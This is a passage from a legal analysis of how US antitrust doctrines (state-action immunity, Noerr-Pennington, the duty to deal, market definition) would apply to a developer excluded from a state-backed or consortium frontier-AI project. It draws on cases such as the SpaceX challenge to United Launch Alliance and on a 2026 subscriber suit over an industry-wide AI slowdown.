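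The Court said the supervisor must review the substance of each anticompetitive decision, must have the power to veto or change it, and must not be an active participant in the market. Supervision is inadequate if the supervisor could intervene but never does. Beyond these requirements, whether supervision is adequate depends on the circumstances, and officials do not have to manage a board's daily work.

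### Secret deals with officials

An excluded developer may suspect that a competitor won the state's favour through a corrupt bargain, as Omni Outdoor Advertising did in South Carolina. Omni began putting up billboards around Columbia in 1981. A local company managed 95% of the billboards in the area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Shields Local Officials From Antitrust Suits*. In 1982 the city restricted the size, location and spacing of new billboards, which hurt Omni far more than the local company, whose billboards were already standing. Omni alleged that council members had secretly agreed to protect the local company's monopoly and share in the benefits.

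A jury found for Omni, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment by six votes to three in *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991). State law gave the city authority over billboards, and the majority held that an alleged conspiracy with a private company does not remove the city's antitrust immunity. The majority reasoned that almost every regulation helps some people and harms others, so a conspiracy exception would require courts to examine officials' motives in many cases.

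The ruling removes antitrust law as a remedy for favouritism, though bribery is still a crime. A lawyer for a builders' association told the Los Angeles Times that it let wrongdoers go free. But the immunity covered only the city's regulation, and Omni had also accused its competitor of spreading false rumours, charging artificially low rates and trying to make customers break their contracts. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether those private acts alone supported the verdict.

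### When the state is selling something

The *Omni* decision also mentioned a possible exception for a state that acts as a commercial participant in a market rather than a regulator. This would matter if a state sold access to its own frontier model. *The Market-participant Exception to State-action Immunity from Antitrust Liability*, a law journal article, warns that without the exception, a government short of money could enter a market and charge monopoly prices. It adds that appeals courts are split on the question and that the Supreme Court left it open in the Georgia hospital case.

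The exception is a weak basis for a lawsuit. *States and Municipalities with Federal Antitrust Immunity Unlikely to Be Affected*, a note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that the Seventh Circuit refused to apply it in 2019. The Sixth Circuit held in 2012 that a state is incapable of making an agreement that violates the Sherman Act, according to *VIBO Corp. v. Conway*, a case summary from the National Association of Attorneys General. The argument for the exception is still good where a state competes with private firms for profit, because the state is then using a privilege of government to win customers. A developer should plead the exception where the local appeals court has not rejected it, but should not depend on it.

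### State computing programmes

States have begun to build computing centres for AI, but the two best-known programmes do not create monopolies. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster intended partly to widen access to computing power. The consortium is to have 14 members from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations and public-interest groups, along with technical experts. It must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but the CalCompute provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law also imposes transparency duties on frontier developers, and it does not limit who may train models.

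New York's programme is further along. Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in January 2024 as a partnership of public and private universities and a research foundation, with a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo. State money and private donations pay for it, and researchers at the member institutions use it for work in the public interest. A commercial developer cannot simply rent time there, but it can buy computing power elsewhere and train any model it likes in New York, so the restriction does not extend to the wider market.

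Neither programme gives anyone an exclusive right to train frontier models. A dispute over access might still arise if commercial laboratories gained control over who could use a state centre and the centre became much cheaper than private alternatives.

### An invented consortium

Suppose a state charters a consortium to run such a centre. By statute, the consortium chooses which developers may train frontier models there and should keep their number small. Five of its nine directors work for laboratories that use the centre. Whenever the board refuses an application, the state's technology secretary reads the file, hears the applicant, and confirms or reverses the refusal in writing. The board refuses the hypothetical developer, and the secretary confirms the refusal after a proper review. The developer's antitrust claim would very probably fail, because the legislature chose to limit competition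 and an official with no stake in the market made the final decision.

The board would lose its immunity if refusals became final after 30 days unless the secretary objected, and the secretary never opened the file. It would also lose it if the secretary checked only that the directors had followed their own voting rules, or if a panel of laboratory employees took over the secretary's job.

The developer would also have a case if the secretary reviewed the limit on users carefully but the statute were vaguer. If the legislature had given the consortium only the usual powers of a corporation, the limit would be the board's own policy, and the secretary's review could not make it the legislature's. The same would be true if the technology department had created the limit without a statute authorizing it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a governor's order would be enough without a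 statute.

The board's make-up also matters. If salaried officials with no interest in any laboratory held all nine seats, the consortium would look like an ordinary state agency and could probably keep its immunity without the secretary's review. A city that ran the centre under the same statute would certainly not need that review.

Evidence of favouritism would not help the developer much. If one of the laboratories had donated to the governor's campaign and the secretary then confirmed the refusal on proper grounds, the developer could not use the donation to defeat the immunity under *Omni*. The developer would do better to look for private conduct that the statute does not cover. For example, if the five laboratories agreed to press commercial cloud companies not to rent to the developer, that agreement would have no immunity, because the legislature had given the laboratories a say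 only over the state's centre.

Even if the defendants lose immunity, the developer must still prove an antitrust violation. It must also sue defendants from whom it can recover damages. The Constitution generally protects a state and its agencies from private damages claims in federal court, and since 1984 a federal statute has barred antitrust damages against local governments. The laboratories on the board would therefore be the natural defendants. If the refusal forced the developer to pay $100 million more for computing power elsewhere, they could owe it $300 million. They might ask the state to promise in advance to cover such damages, and the Court noted in the dental case that states may do this for their board members.

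Federal enforcers would also have more reason to act against a state-granted monopoly than against a project their own administration sponsors. The FTC brought the hospital and dental cases, and the Justice Department brought the trucking case. In the dental case, the FTC ordered the board to stop sending its letters and to notify everyone who had received one, but did not seek damages. A similar order against the consortium might help the developer more than damages would.

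## Separating lobbying for a monopoly from private agreement

In the South Carolina billboard case, the Supreme Court protected the local billboard company as well as the city. The company had asked the council for restrictions that hurt its rival. The Court applied the Noerr-Pennington rule, under which asking federal, state or local government for an anticompetitive measure is not itself an antitrust violation.

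Laboratories that wanted an exclusive project would have to ask the government for one, probably together and over many months. An excluded developer cannot sue them for asking. But companies that lobby together also have many opportunities to make private agreements, and the rule that protects lobbying does not protect those agreements.

### Railroads against trucks

After the Second World War, railroads in the eastern United States were losing long-distance freight to trucks. Twenty-four of them backed a publicity campaign against the trucking industry. Their public relations firm circulated material that seemed to come from independent civic groups. In Pennsylvania, the railroads helped persuade the governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. A group of trucking companies sued and won at trial. The judge found that the railroads had wanted to destroy them as competitors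 and had deceived the public.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). It reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business, and that an agreement to seek a law has little in common with price fixing or a boycott. If the law passes, the restraint comes from the government. Officials also need to know what people want, and people with money at stake often know the subject best. The railroads' wish to ruin the truckers therefore did not make their lobbying illegal under the Act.

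The Court was interpreting the statute, but it did so with the First Amendment right to petition the government in mind, and it would not lightly assume that Congress had meant to restrict that right. It disapproved of the disguised publicity but did not think the Sherman Act was meant to police political campaigns. It treated the damage to the truckers' relations with their customers as incidental to the campaign.

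### The coal companies and the union

The second case began as a dispute over unpaid contributions to a miners' welfare fund. Phillips Brothers, a small coal company in Tennessee, replied that the United Mine Workers union had conspired with large coal companies to drive small ones out of business. It alleged that they had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity producer, and had then urged the TVA to buy less coal on the spot market, where much of its buying was exempt from that wage. A jury found against the union.

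The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The Court held that joint lobbying intended to eliminate competition is lawful, even as part of a wider illegal scheme. Phillips Brothers therefore could not recover for losses caused by the Secretary's decision. It could still pursue its claim that the union had agreed with the large companies to impose their wage scale on smaller ones, because that would have been a private agreement.

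A footnote in the decision, important to plaintiffs, allows a judge to let a jury hear about protected lobbying if it helps explain the purpose of other conduct. PanAmSat could not use the Intelsat resolutions for this purpose because Comsat was immune from legal process as well as liability. An excluded developer whose opponents had only Noerr-Pennington protection could show the jury a lobbying memo to explain why those opponents later refused to deal with it.

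The rule protects some lobbying that harms competition. Robert Bork, who wanted to cut back much of antitrust law, nevertheless warned in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that abusing government procedures was an increasingly dangerous way to harm competitors. A law can exclude a rival more completely than any private scheme, and taxpayers pay to enforce it. But without the rule, any company that asked for safety regulation could face treble damages if the regulation burdened a competitor. The harm is worth accepting when a legislature makes the decision in public and can reverse it. The case for the rule is weaker when a company misleads an agency that has little ability to check the company's claims.

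### Sham petitions

The rule does not protect a sham, which is a petition that a company uses to harm a competitor through the process itself rather than the government's decision. In the billboard case, the Supreme Court gave the example of frivolous objections to a competitor's licence application, filed only to cause expense and delay. Lobbying for an exclusive project would hardly ever be a sham, because the laboratories would actually want the law.

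The sham exception is more useful once there is a regulator. In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), smaller trucking companies alleged that larger ones had agreed to oppose their applications for operating rights, whether or not the objections had merit, and had jointly funded the effort. The Supreme Court held that the right to petition extends to agencies and courts. It still let the case proceed, because a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims could effectively bar competitors from those agencies and courts.

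The Court set a stricter test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Eight film studios had sued a resort for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to guests for viewing in their rooms. The studios lost, and the resort argued that their lawsuit had been a sham. The Court held that the resort first had to show that the lawsuit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically have expected to win. Only then would a court ask whether the studios had meant to interfere with a competitor's business through the legal process itself rather than its outcome. The copyright question was unsettled when the studios sued, so their suit was not a sham, whatever their motive.

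Some appeals courts apply a looser test to a series of petitions. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether a company filed them as part of a policy of harassment, without regard to merit. In a 1994 case about 29 filings by labour unions, the court found no sham because the unions had succeeded in 15 of them.

Suppose the draft treaty's approval rule were in force, and the project's laboratories objected to each of the developer's ten requests for a training run. If the regulator accepted six of the objections, the developer would almost certainly lose a sham claim. If the regulator rejected all ten, and emails showed that the laboratories had written the objections before reading the requests, the developer would have a good case in the Ninth Circuit. In a court that applied the 1993 test to every petition, the developer would have to show that at least one objection, judged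 on its own, was baseless.

Lobbying that involves deception is harder to judge. The Supreme Court tolerated deception in the railroads' publicity campaign, but said in 1972 that misrepresentations have less protection before an agency or court that is deciding a case. In 2004 the FTC went further and refused to protect the oil company Unocal, which had allegedly told California regulators that its research on cleaner petrol was not proprietary while it sought patents that the resulting rules would make valuable. Unocal settled in 2005 and gave up the patents. A laboratory might likewise persuade an AI regulator to require a safety technique without revealing that it had applied for a patent on it. Federal enforcers could cite the Unocal decision if they sued, but it came from the FTC and not the Supreme Court.

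### Private standards

Many American states and cities base their building rules on the National Electrical Code, written by a private body called the National Fire Protection Association. In 1980 the association's members were to vote on whether to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel tubing, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

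A plastics company, Indian Head, sued and won $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube argued that the vote was an attempt to influence the governments that adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. The jury had awarded damages only for the code's own effect in the market, for example because buyers avoided unapproved products, and not for any government's decision to adopt it. The dissenters feared the ruling would discourage private groups from writing useful safety codes.

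The Court objected to the steel companies packing the meeting, not to private standards themselves. It said the companies could have argued the merits of their case within the association's rules. If AI laboratories ran a safety standards body and used their votes to keep a competitor's models off its approved list, they could be liable for the customers the competitor lost as a result. They would be protected if they made the same arguments to a federal agency and the agency banned the models.

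### Boycotts meant to press government

In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly represented criminal defendants who could not afford to pay. The city paid them $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. The fees had been low for years, and many officials sympathised with the lawyers. The lawyers agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and within about two weeks it raised the rate to $35 for all work.

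In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Noerr-Pennington rule did not protect lawyers who had used a boycott to get a law passed. The boycott itself restrained competition, whereas the railroads in *Noerr* had asked for a law that would do so. All the justices agreed on this point, although three objected to condemning the boycott without examining the lawyers' market power.

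AI laboratories could therefore not agree to suspend services to federal agencies until Congress gave them a monopoly. Whether they could jointly pause training to press for safety regulation is less clear. They could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), which protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. But the Court distinguished that case from the lawyers' boycott because the residents sought no special economic advantage. Laboratories that paused to obtain rules binding on everyone would have a better argument than the lawyers did, unless the rules also shut out their competitors.

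### Government as a buyer

A government might create a monopoly through its purchases rather than by statute, for instance by promising to buy frontier models only from the project. Courts disagree about whether the rule protects companies that seek such a contract. In *George R. Whitten, Jr., Inc. v. Paddock Pool Builders* (1970), a manufacturer had allegedly persuaded public bodies to write swimming pool specifications that only its products could meet. The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, denied protection because the officials were buying a product, not making policy.

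The Ninth Circuit rejected any such commercial exception in 1982, in a case about large car rental companies that had lobbied publicly owned airports to keep a competitor out. *Pennington* gives some support to that view, because part of the lobbying in that case concerned which coal the TVA should buy. The Ninth Circuit's view also makes more sense for frontier AI, because a decision to rely on one supplier for national security would be a matter of policy even if it took the form of a contract. The ruling is a drawback of suing in California, which is otherwise an attractive place for the developer to sue. The disagreement does not extend to rigged bids. If three laboratories agreed that only one of them would bid for the project and the others would become its subcontractors, none of them could defend that agreement as a petition.

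### Lobbying abroad

Forethought's plan has nine founding countries, so American laboratories might also lobby in London or Tokyo. The First Amendment is a weak basis for the rule there, because the right to petition concerns Americans' own government. In 1971, a federal trial court in California refused to apply the rule to dealings with Persian Gulf rulers. The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *Coastal States Marketing, Inc. v. Hunt* (1983), reasoning that the Sherman Act was never aimed at petitions, whoever receives them. That is the better reading of *Noerr*, because the opinion began by interpreting the statute. The Justice Department and the FTC also said in 1995 that they would treat petitions to foreign governments the same way as petitions to the US government.

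The rule that protects lobbying does not necessarily protect a company that already holds a foreign government's mandate. During the Second World War, Canada made a Canadian subsidiary of Union Carbide its exclusive agent for buying vanadium, a metal used in steel, and allocating it to Canadian industry. Continental Ore, an American dealer, alleged that the subsidiary had used this role to shut it out of Canada on its parent's instructions. In *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the rule did not apply because the subsidiary was doing business rather than seeking a law. Nothing indicated that Canadian officials had ordered the exclusion or would have approved of it.

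### *Buist v. Anthropic*

*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, the subscribers' lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, shows how hard it can be to tell a political campaign from an agreement. The subscribers filed it on 18 September 2026 on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Stan, they allege a breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act and want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

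The alleged agreement centres on the essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, which Amodei published on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it that day. The subscribers treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and called on government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani reported both episodes). The subscribers allege that the companies made their agreement entirely in public, and the filing contains no internal documents or statements from confidential witnesses.

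The subscribers have tried to avoid the Noerr-Pennington rule by not objecting to requests for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. According to Huamani, they object to a "shortcut" in which the companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They accept that each company may slow its own work for safety, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

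Amodei's essay is hard to classify because it addressed several audiences. Its appeal to government for a narrow waiver was a petition, which the rule protects even though President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. A proposal to competitors does not become a petition by appearing in the same essay. The companies could argue that the whole exchange was a public debate about what the law should be, as the railroads' campaign was. That argument would cover the public statements, but not any private commitment that followed them.

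The subscribers' most useful evidence is therefore a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy. Stan reports that, three days after the essay, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This shows contact between those three competitors, but not with SpaceXAI, and the three could have spent those weeks comparing safety tests without promising to delay anything.

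The subscribers also argue that the talk of a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. *Pennington* may allow them to use the request as evidence, but it is weak. A cautious company asks about the law before it acts, and a court that treated the question as a confession would discourage others from asking.

To survive a motion to dismiss, the subscribers must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible. Under *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), alleging that competitors behaved alike is not enough. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court hearing *Buist*, recently applied this requirement in a case against Apple and Google. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Freed From Search Engine Collusion Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that the court upheld the dismissal of claims that Apple had agreed not to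 compete with Google in search, because the plaintiffs had not sufficiently alleged a conspiracy.

Anthropic's later securities filing could help either side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that the company will accept evaluators inside its offices even if other companies don't, but that the rest of its slowdown plan must apply across the industry. The company could cite this as evidence that in October it was still waiting for an agreement. The subscribers could answer that independent decisions are unlikely to produce a slowdown that makes sense only if everyone joins.

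The four companies did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment, and by early December the press had reported neither a formal answer from them nor a ruling. The claim looks weak on the public statements alone. Nobody is reported to have promised to delay a particular model, limit a training run or accept a penalty for going faster. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in a pause that each laboratory decides on for itself, even under public pressure. If documents revealed agreed limits or dates, the Noerr-Pennington rule would not protect the companies.

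### A timeline for an invented project

Companies planning an exclusive project would probably leave more evidence of an agreement, because they would need contracts and a charter. Suppose three leading laboratories want such a project, and the hypothetical developer is their main competitor. Over one year, the three laboratories take the steps below.

| Month | What the laboratories do | Does the Noerr-Pennington rule protect it? |
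|---|---|---|
| January | Jointly ask Congress to ban frontier training outside one project | Yes |
| February | Draft a charter that excludes the developer, and give it to a congressional committee | Yes |
| March | Agree which of them will sell to banks and which to hospitals, starting at once | No |
| April | Agree with a chipmaker that it will sell the developer no more chips until Congress votes | No |
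| May | Tell federal agencies that they will all suspend service unless the bill passes | No |
| September | Stop their separate training because the new law requires it | No, but obeying the law is a defence |
| October | Object to the developer's application for a research permit | Yes, unless the objection is a sham |
| November | Vote in a private standards body to reject the developer's smaller, lawful models | Probably not |

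The February draft is protected even if Congress enacts it word for word. Legislators often use text that interested companies have written, and the ban would still be Congress's decision. The laboratories could even add the March division of customers to the draft without being liable for asking Congress to impose it. They became liable when they began to divide customers without waiting for a law.

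The laboratories would probably defend the April agreement as an early step towards a policy Congress was about to adopt. That defence should fail, because in April the developer was free to buy chips, and the companies that cut it off used private power to do what only a law could do. If their aim was to show Congress that a ban would work, they were like the Washington lawyers, who restrained trade to get a law. The bill's passage in September would not excuse the earlier conduct unless Congress said so, as it did for the programme that matches medical residents with hospitals.

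If the chip refusal cost the developer $200 million in profit before September, it could claim $600 million in trebled damages. The ban eliminates its entire yearly profit of $1 billion from September, and it could recover none of that from the laboratories, however hard they had lobbied. The laboratories would try to reduce the $200 million figure by arguing that customers were already leaving because they expected the bill to pass. The developer should therefore record each cancelled chip order and each customer's stated reason for leaving.

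When the laboratories stop their separate training in September, they are obeying a statute. As Felstead points out, compliance with a binding legal mandate is not a conspiracy among competitors. But the mandate protects only the conduct it requires. If the law bans frontier training but allows smaller models, and the chipmaker still refuses to supply the developer because of the April agreement, the refusal is private conduct and the developer's claim for it continues to grow.

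## Proving a violation, an injury and a remedy in a US court

Once the excluded developer has found conduct that no immunity covers, it must prove, as in any ordinary antitrust case, that the defendants broke the law and that this violation, rather than something lawful, caused its loss. SpaceX failed on causation when it challenged a government-backed rocket-launch monopoly in 2005.

### Defining the market

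The developer would have to define a market for a monopolisation claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act, because a court cannot tell whether a firm has a monopoly without knowing which products compete with its own. The developer would not have to define one if the laboratories had agreed to divide up customers between them, because such agreements are illegal per se.

The usual way to define the market is to imagine that one company sold every frontier model and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. Suppose a unit of use sells for $10 and costs $4 to provide. A 5% increase raises the profit on each unit from $6 to $6.50, so the company gains unless it loses more than 7.7% of its sales (0.50 ÷ 6.50). If it would lose less than that to smaller models, frontier models are a market of their own. If it would lose more, the court should add the smaller models to the market,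 which will reduce the project's share.

Whether customers would switch to a substitute depends on the starting price. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1956), du Pont made about 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States. The Supreme Court placed cellophane in a wider market for flexible wrapping, where du Pont had less than 20%. Economists have criticised the decision because a monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, and at that price even poor substitutes look like competitors. The developer should therefore define the market using prices from before the project began, when several laboratories were competing.

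Government rules can help define a market. When Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their launch businesses, the FTC described the market in its *Complaint* (2007) by a rocket's ability to lift at least 4,150 pounds to a low polar orbit, or an equivalent load. It counted only American suppliers, because federal law and national security required the government to buy from them.

The developer might try to use the threshold of 10^27 floating-point operations in Forethought's draft treaty in the same way. But customers pay for what a model can do, and a better training method might let a model below the threshold do the same work as one above it. The developer would do better to show which tasks customers cannot complete without a frontier model and what they pay for those tasks.

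### Monopoly power and exclusionary conduct

Courts usually infer monopoly power from a large market share that newcomers cannot easily erode. In a 1945 case about aluminium, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% was enough, 60% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little. A project with the only frontier models would easily have monopoly power if those models were a separate market.

Charging a monopoly price is not an offence, however, so the developer must identify conduct by the defendants that excluded rivals. If a valid statute gave them the monopoly and they merely used it, the developer has no claim under section 2. Contracts that penalise customers for using other models, or deals that keep chips from rivals, could support a claim.

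*United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2001) shows how a court weighs such conduct. Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. It restricted how computer makers and internet providers could promote Netscape's browser, which might have become a base for programs that ran on any operating system. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., first asked whether each restriction harmed competition and then whether Microsoft had a legitimate reason for it. If Microsoft gave one, the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

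Suppose the project has bought a chipmaker's entire output for two years. If it needs all the chips for training, it has a good reason for the purchase. But if half of them sit in a warehouse, or the contract stops the chipmaker from selling even chips the project rejects, the developer has strong evidence that the purpose was to exclude competitors.

The Microsoft decision also helps new companies. Netscape did not yet compete with Windows, but the court saw that a monopolist could destroy challengers while they were small if the law protected only existing competitors. But the government brought that case and did not have to prove a loss of its own, as a private developer seeking damages must.

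### The duty to deal with rivals

An excluded developer might want the court to make the project share its models or computers. American law rarely allows this, because a firm acting alone may generally choose whom to deal with, even if it has a monopoly.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company then demanded that Highlands accept 12.5% of the revenue, well below its usual share, and ended the ticket when Highlands refused. It also refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $7.5 million after trebling, because the larger company had given up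 sales and annoyed its own customers to weaken a competitor.

In *Verizon v. Trinko*, the Court placed *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of section 2. Verizon had never chosen to share its network and did not sell the services in question to the public, so its refusal did not suggest that it was sacrificing profit. The Court was also cautious because forced sharing gives firms less reason to build and requires judges to set the price and terms.

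The Ninth Circuit turned these decisions into a demanding test in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). The defendant must have ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason must have been to give up short-term profit to exclude competition, and it must already sell the product to similar customers. A project that had never served the developer would have no duty to start. The developer would have a chance if one of the laboratories had rented it computers at a profit for three years, stopped when the laboratory joined the project, and kept renting the same machines to other customers.

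Courts are stricter when competitors jointly refuse to deal. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, let members make it much harder for local competitors to join, and barred members from selling its news to outsiders. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act, even though other news agencies existed. The laboratories in a consortium might reply that they had become one enterprise, which cannot conspire with itself. The Court rejected a similar argument from the National Football League's teams in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), because each team remained a separate business with its own interests.

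The developer should therefore find out who refused it. If the members voted to keep it out and still sell competing products, it can rely on the *Associated Press* decision without having to fit within the narrow exception in *Aspen*. If they have merged completely, the refusal is the act of one firm, and the developer would do better to challenge the merger.

### Safety as a defence

The project's members would certainly argue that they had excluded the developer for safety. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a serious obstacle to that argument. In that case, a society of about 69,000 engineers unsuccessfully argued that safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. The ban, which was in the society's ethics code, stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer.

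Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that a restraint promotes competition, but not that competition is undesirable. The Supreme Court therefore did not ask whether price competition would make engineers' work dangerous. Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition generally produces better and cheaper goods, so a group that thinks its industry is an exception has to persuade Congress.

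Defenders of an AI project could reply that competition improves quality only when customers suffer from poor quality, and that a company might be happy with a dangerous model that harms strangers. But a collapsing bridge also kills strangers, and the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

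A more promising reply is that some restrictions make a product better. Two justices in the engineers' case wrote separately to leave more room for professional rules. The Third Circuit went further in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). Leading universities had agreed not to compete on financial aid for students admitted to more than one of them, and the court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had opened the universities to more poor students. The Supreme Court was less receptive in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), where it held that college sport's social aims did not justify relaxing the usual analysis.

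These decisions leave some room for safety measures short of a monopoly. Laboratories that share a dangerous model could probably require every user to pass the same security test. They would struggle to justify excluding a developer that passed, since their real argument would be that another competitor is dangerous. A court frightened by the evidence might stretch the law, but the laboratories would be unwise to invest billions of dollars on that assumption.

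### The launch merger

The case closest to one an excluded developer might bring concerned rocket launches. In 1995 the US Air Force started a programme to launch national security satellites. It had planned to end up with one contractor but kept two, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so that they would compete. In May 2005 the two companies, the only American suppliers of launches for the government's medium and heavy satellites, announced that they would combine their launch businesses in a joint venture called United Launch Alliance (ULA).

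William Kovacic's *Competition Policy Retrospective* describes what followed. Kovacic was one of the FTC commissioners who approved the venture, so he is partly judging his own decision. The companies promised savings of about $150 million a year, but neither the FTC nor the Pentagon considered that a good enough reason for the venture. The Pentagon was persuaded by the argument that reliability would suffer with two teams, because there were too few launches to keep both in practice and teams that launched less often had failed more often.

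SpaceX was three years old and had not launched a rocket. Before suing Boeing and Lockheed, it challenged the Air Force's next group of contracts. The Air Force had published a notice giving other companies seven days to show that they could compete, and SpaceX had not responded. SpaceX complained that the Air Force had already allocated 23 launches, running to 2011, to Boeing and Lockheed. The Air Force answered that it was awarding only the contracts for fiscal year 2006.

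A federal judge dismissed SpaceX's challenge in *Space Exploration Technologies Corporation v. The United States* (2005). Only an actual or prospective bidder may bring such a case, and SpaceX admitted that it would not have a suitable rocket before fiscal year 2007. The judge recorded the Air Force's assurance that SpaceX would get every opportunity to compete for later contracts.

### SpaceX's antitrust suit

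SpaceX filed an antitrust suit against Boeing and Lockheed Martin in a federal court in California on 19 October 2005. According to *SpaceX Fighting for USAF Launches*, it asked for damages and an injunction to stop their joint venture. In its complaint, which SpaceRef published as *Full Summons and Complaint by SpaceX against Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin* (2005), SpaceX accused the two companies of conspiring to monopolise government launches and keep newcomers out. It relied on sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, section 7 of the Clayton Act, federal racketeering law and California law.

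Judge Florence-Marie Cooper dismissed the case in February 2006. Satellite Today reported that she found SpaceX "not yet ready to compete". Its Falcon 9, the rocket meant for these missions, would not fly until late 2007 at the earliest, so any claim of future harm was premature. She allowed SpaceX to try again but doubted it would succeed.

On its second attempt, SpaceX made the better argument that it was a full competitor, or at least a serious potential one. Gaskill, in *SpaceX vs Boeing and Lockheed*, explains that launch customers sign contracts years before a rocket flies. Boeing and Lockheed had won Air Force contracts long before their new rockets were ready, and SpaceX already had a government customer for the first Falcon 9 flight, under a contract worth more than $30 million.

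Two weeks after SpaceX filed the new complaint, its smaller rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first flight. Judge Cooper dismissed the case for good on 11 May without oral argument. Space Law Probe's *SpaceX Dismissal Redux* (2006) notes that she mentioned the failure in a footnote as relevant but not decisive. Her main reason was that SpaceX had missed the 2006 contracts because it lacked a suitable rocket, and Boeing and Lockheed had not caused that lack. The Air Force had also made its own decision to subsidise the only two suppliers it considered capable.

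That reasoning was sound for the 2006 contracts but harsher on SpaceX's request to stop the merger. A merger can harm a future competitor long before that company is ready to bid, and by the time it is ready, it may be too late to stop the deal.

### Why the FTC approved the monopoly

The FTC announced its settlement in October 2006, by a vote of five to zero. It had concluded that the venture would create a monopoly and that significant harm to competition was likely. Its order did not try to restore competition between Boeing and Lockheed, because the Pentagon had decided that the benefits to national security were greater. The order dealt with side effects:

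- ULA had to cooperate on equal terms with every company that built government satellites
- Boeing's and Lockheed's satellite businesses had to give other launch companies equal consideration and support
- all three had to protect confidential information that they received from competitors

Kovacic says the FTC had little choice. The commissioners thought a judge would accept the Pentagon's view of national security over theirs. Even if they had won, the Pentagon could have held one last competition and bought only from the winner. So the FTC settled for spoken assurances, left out of the order, that the Pentagon and NASA would help new launch companies, especially SpaceX.

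Boeing and Lockheed Martin (2006) completed the transaction on 1 December, before SpaceX's appeal. In June 2008 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in a few paragraphs, finding the alleged injury and its cause too speculative (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. v. Boeing Co*, 2008). The court did not decide whether SpaceX could sue if the Air Force broke its promise about later contracts. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it shows how a court in the developer's most likely forum might reason.

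### How SpaceX entered the market

SpaceX reached orbit in September 2008, three months after it lost the appeal. That year NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Kovacic regards NASA as the pivotal buyer, because it paid for private launch services and tolerated early failures while the newcomers gained experience.

The military market opened more slowly. In 2012 the Air Force awarded 36 launches to ULA, then the only certified supplier, according to Fortune (2015). SpaceX sued the Air Force in April 2014, and its *Complaint* (2014) called the ULA contract unlawful. This was again a procurement challenge, but SpaceX now had a working rocket. The court refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides settled in January 2015 (Defense One, 2015). ULA kept its contract. SpaceX dropped its claims, and in return the Air Force agreed to work with it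 on certification and opened more launches to competition (SpaceRef, *United States and SpaceX Agree to Settlement*). SpaceX was certified in May 2015.

Prices soon fell. SpaceX won its first Air Force contract with a bid of $83 million, about 40% below what ULA had been charging, and ULA cut the price of its main rocket by about a third. ULA also delivered the reliability the Pentagon had wanted, with 140 launches and no failures by July 2020. But Kovacic doubts that the merger explains this reliability, because the two original teams stayed largely separate for years.

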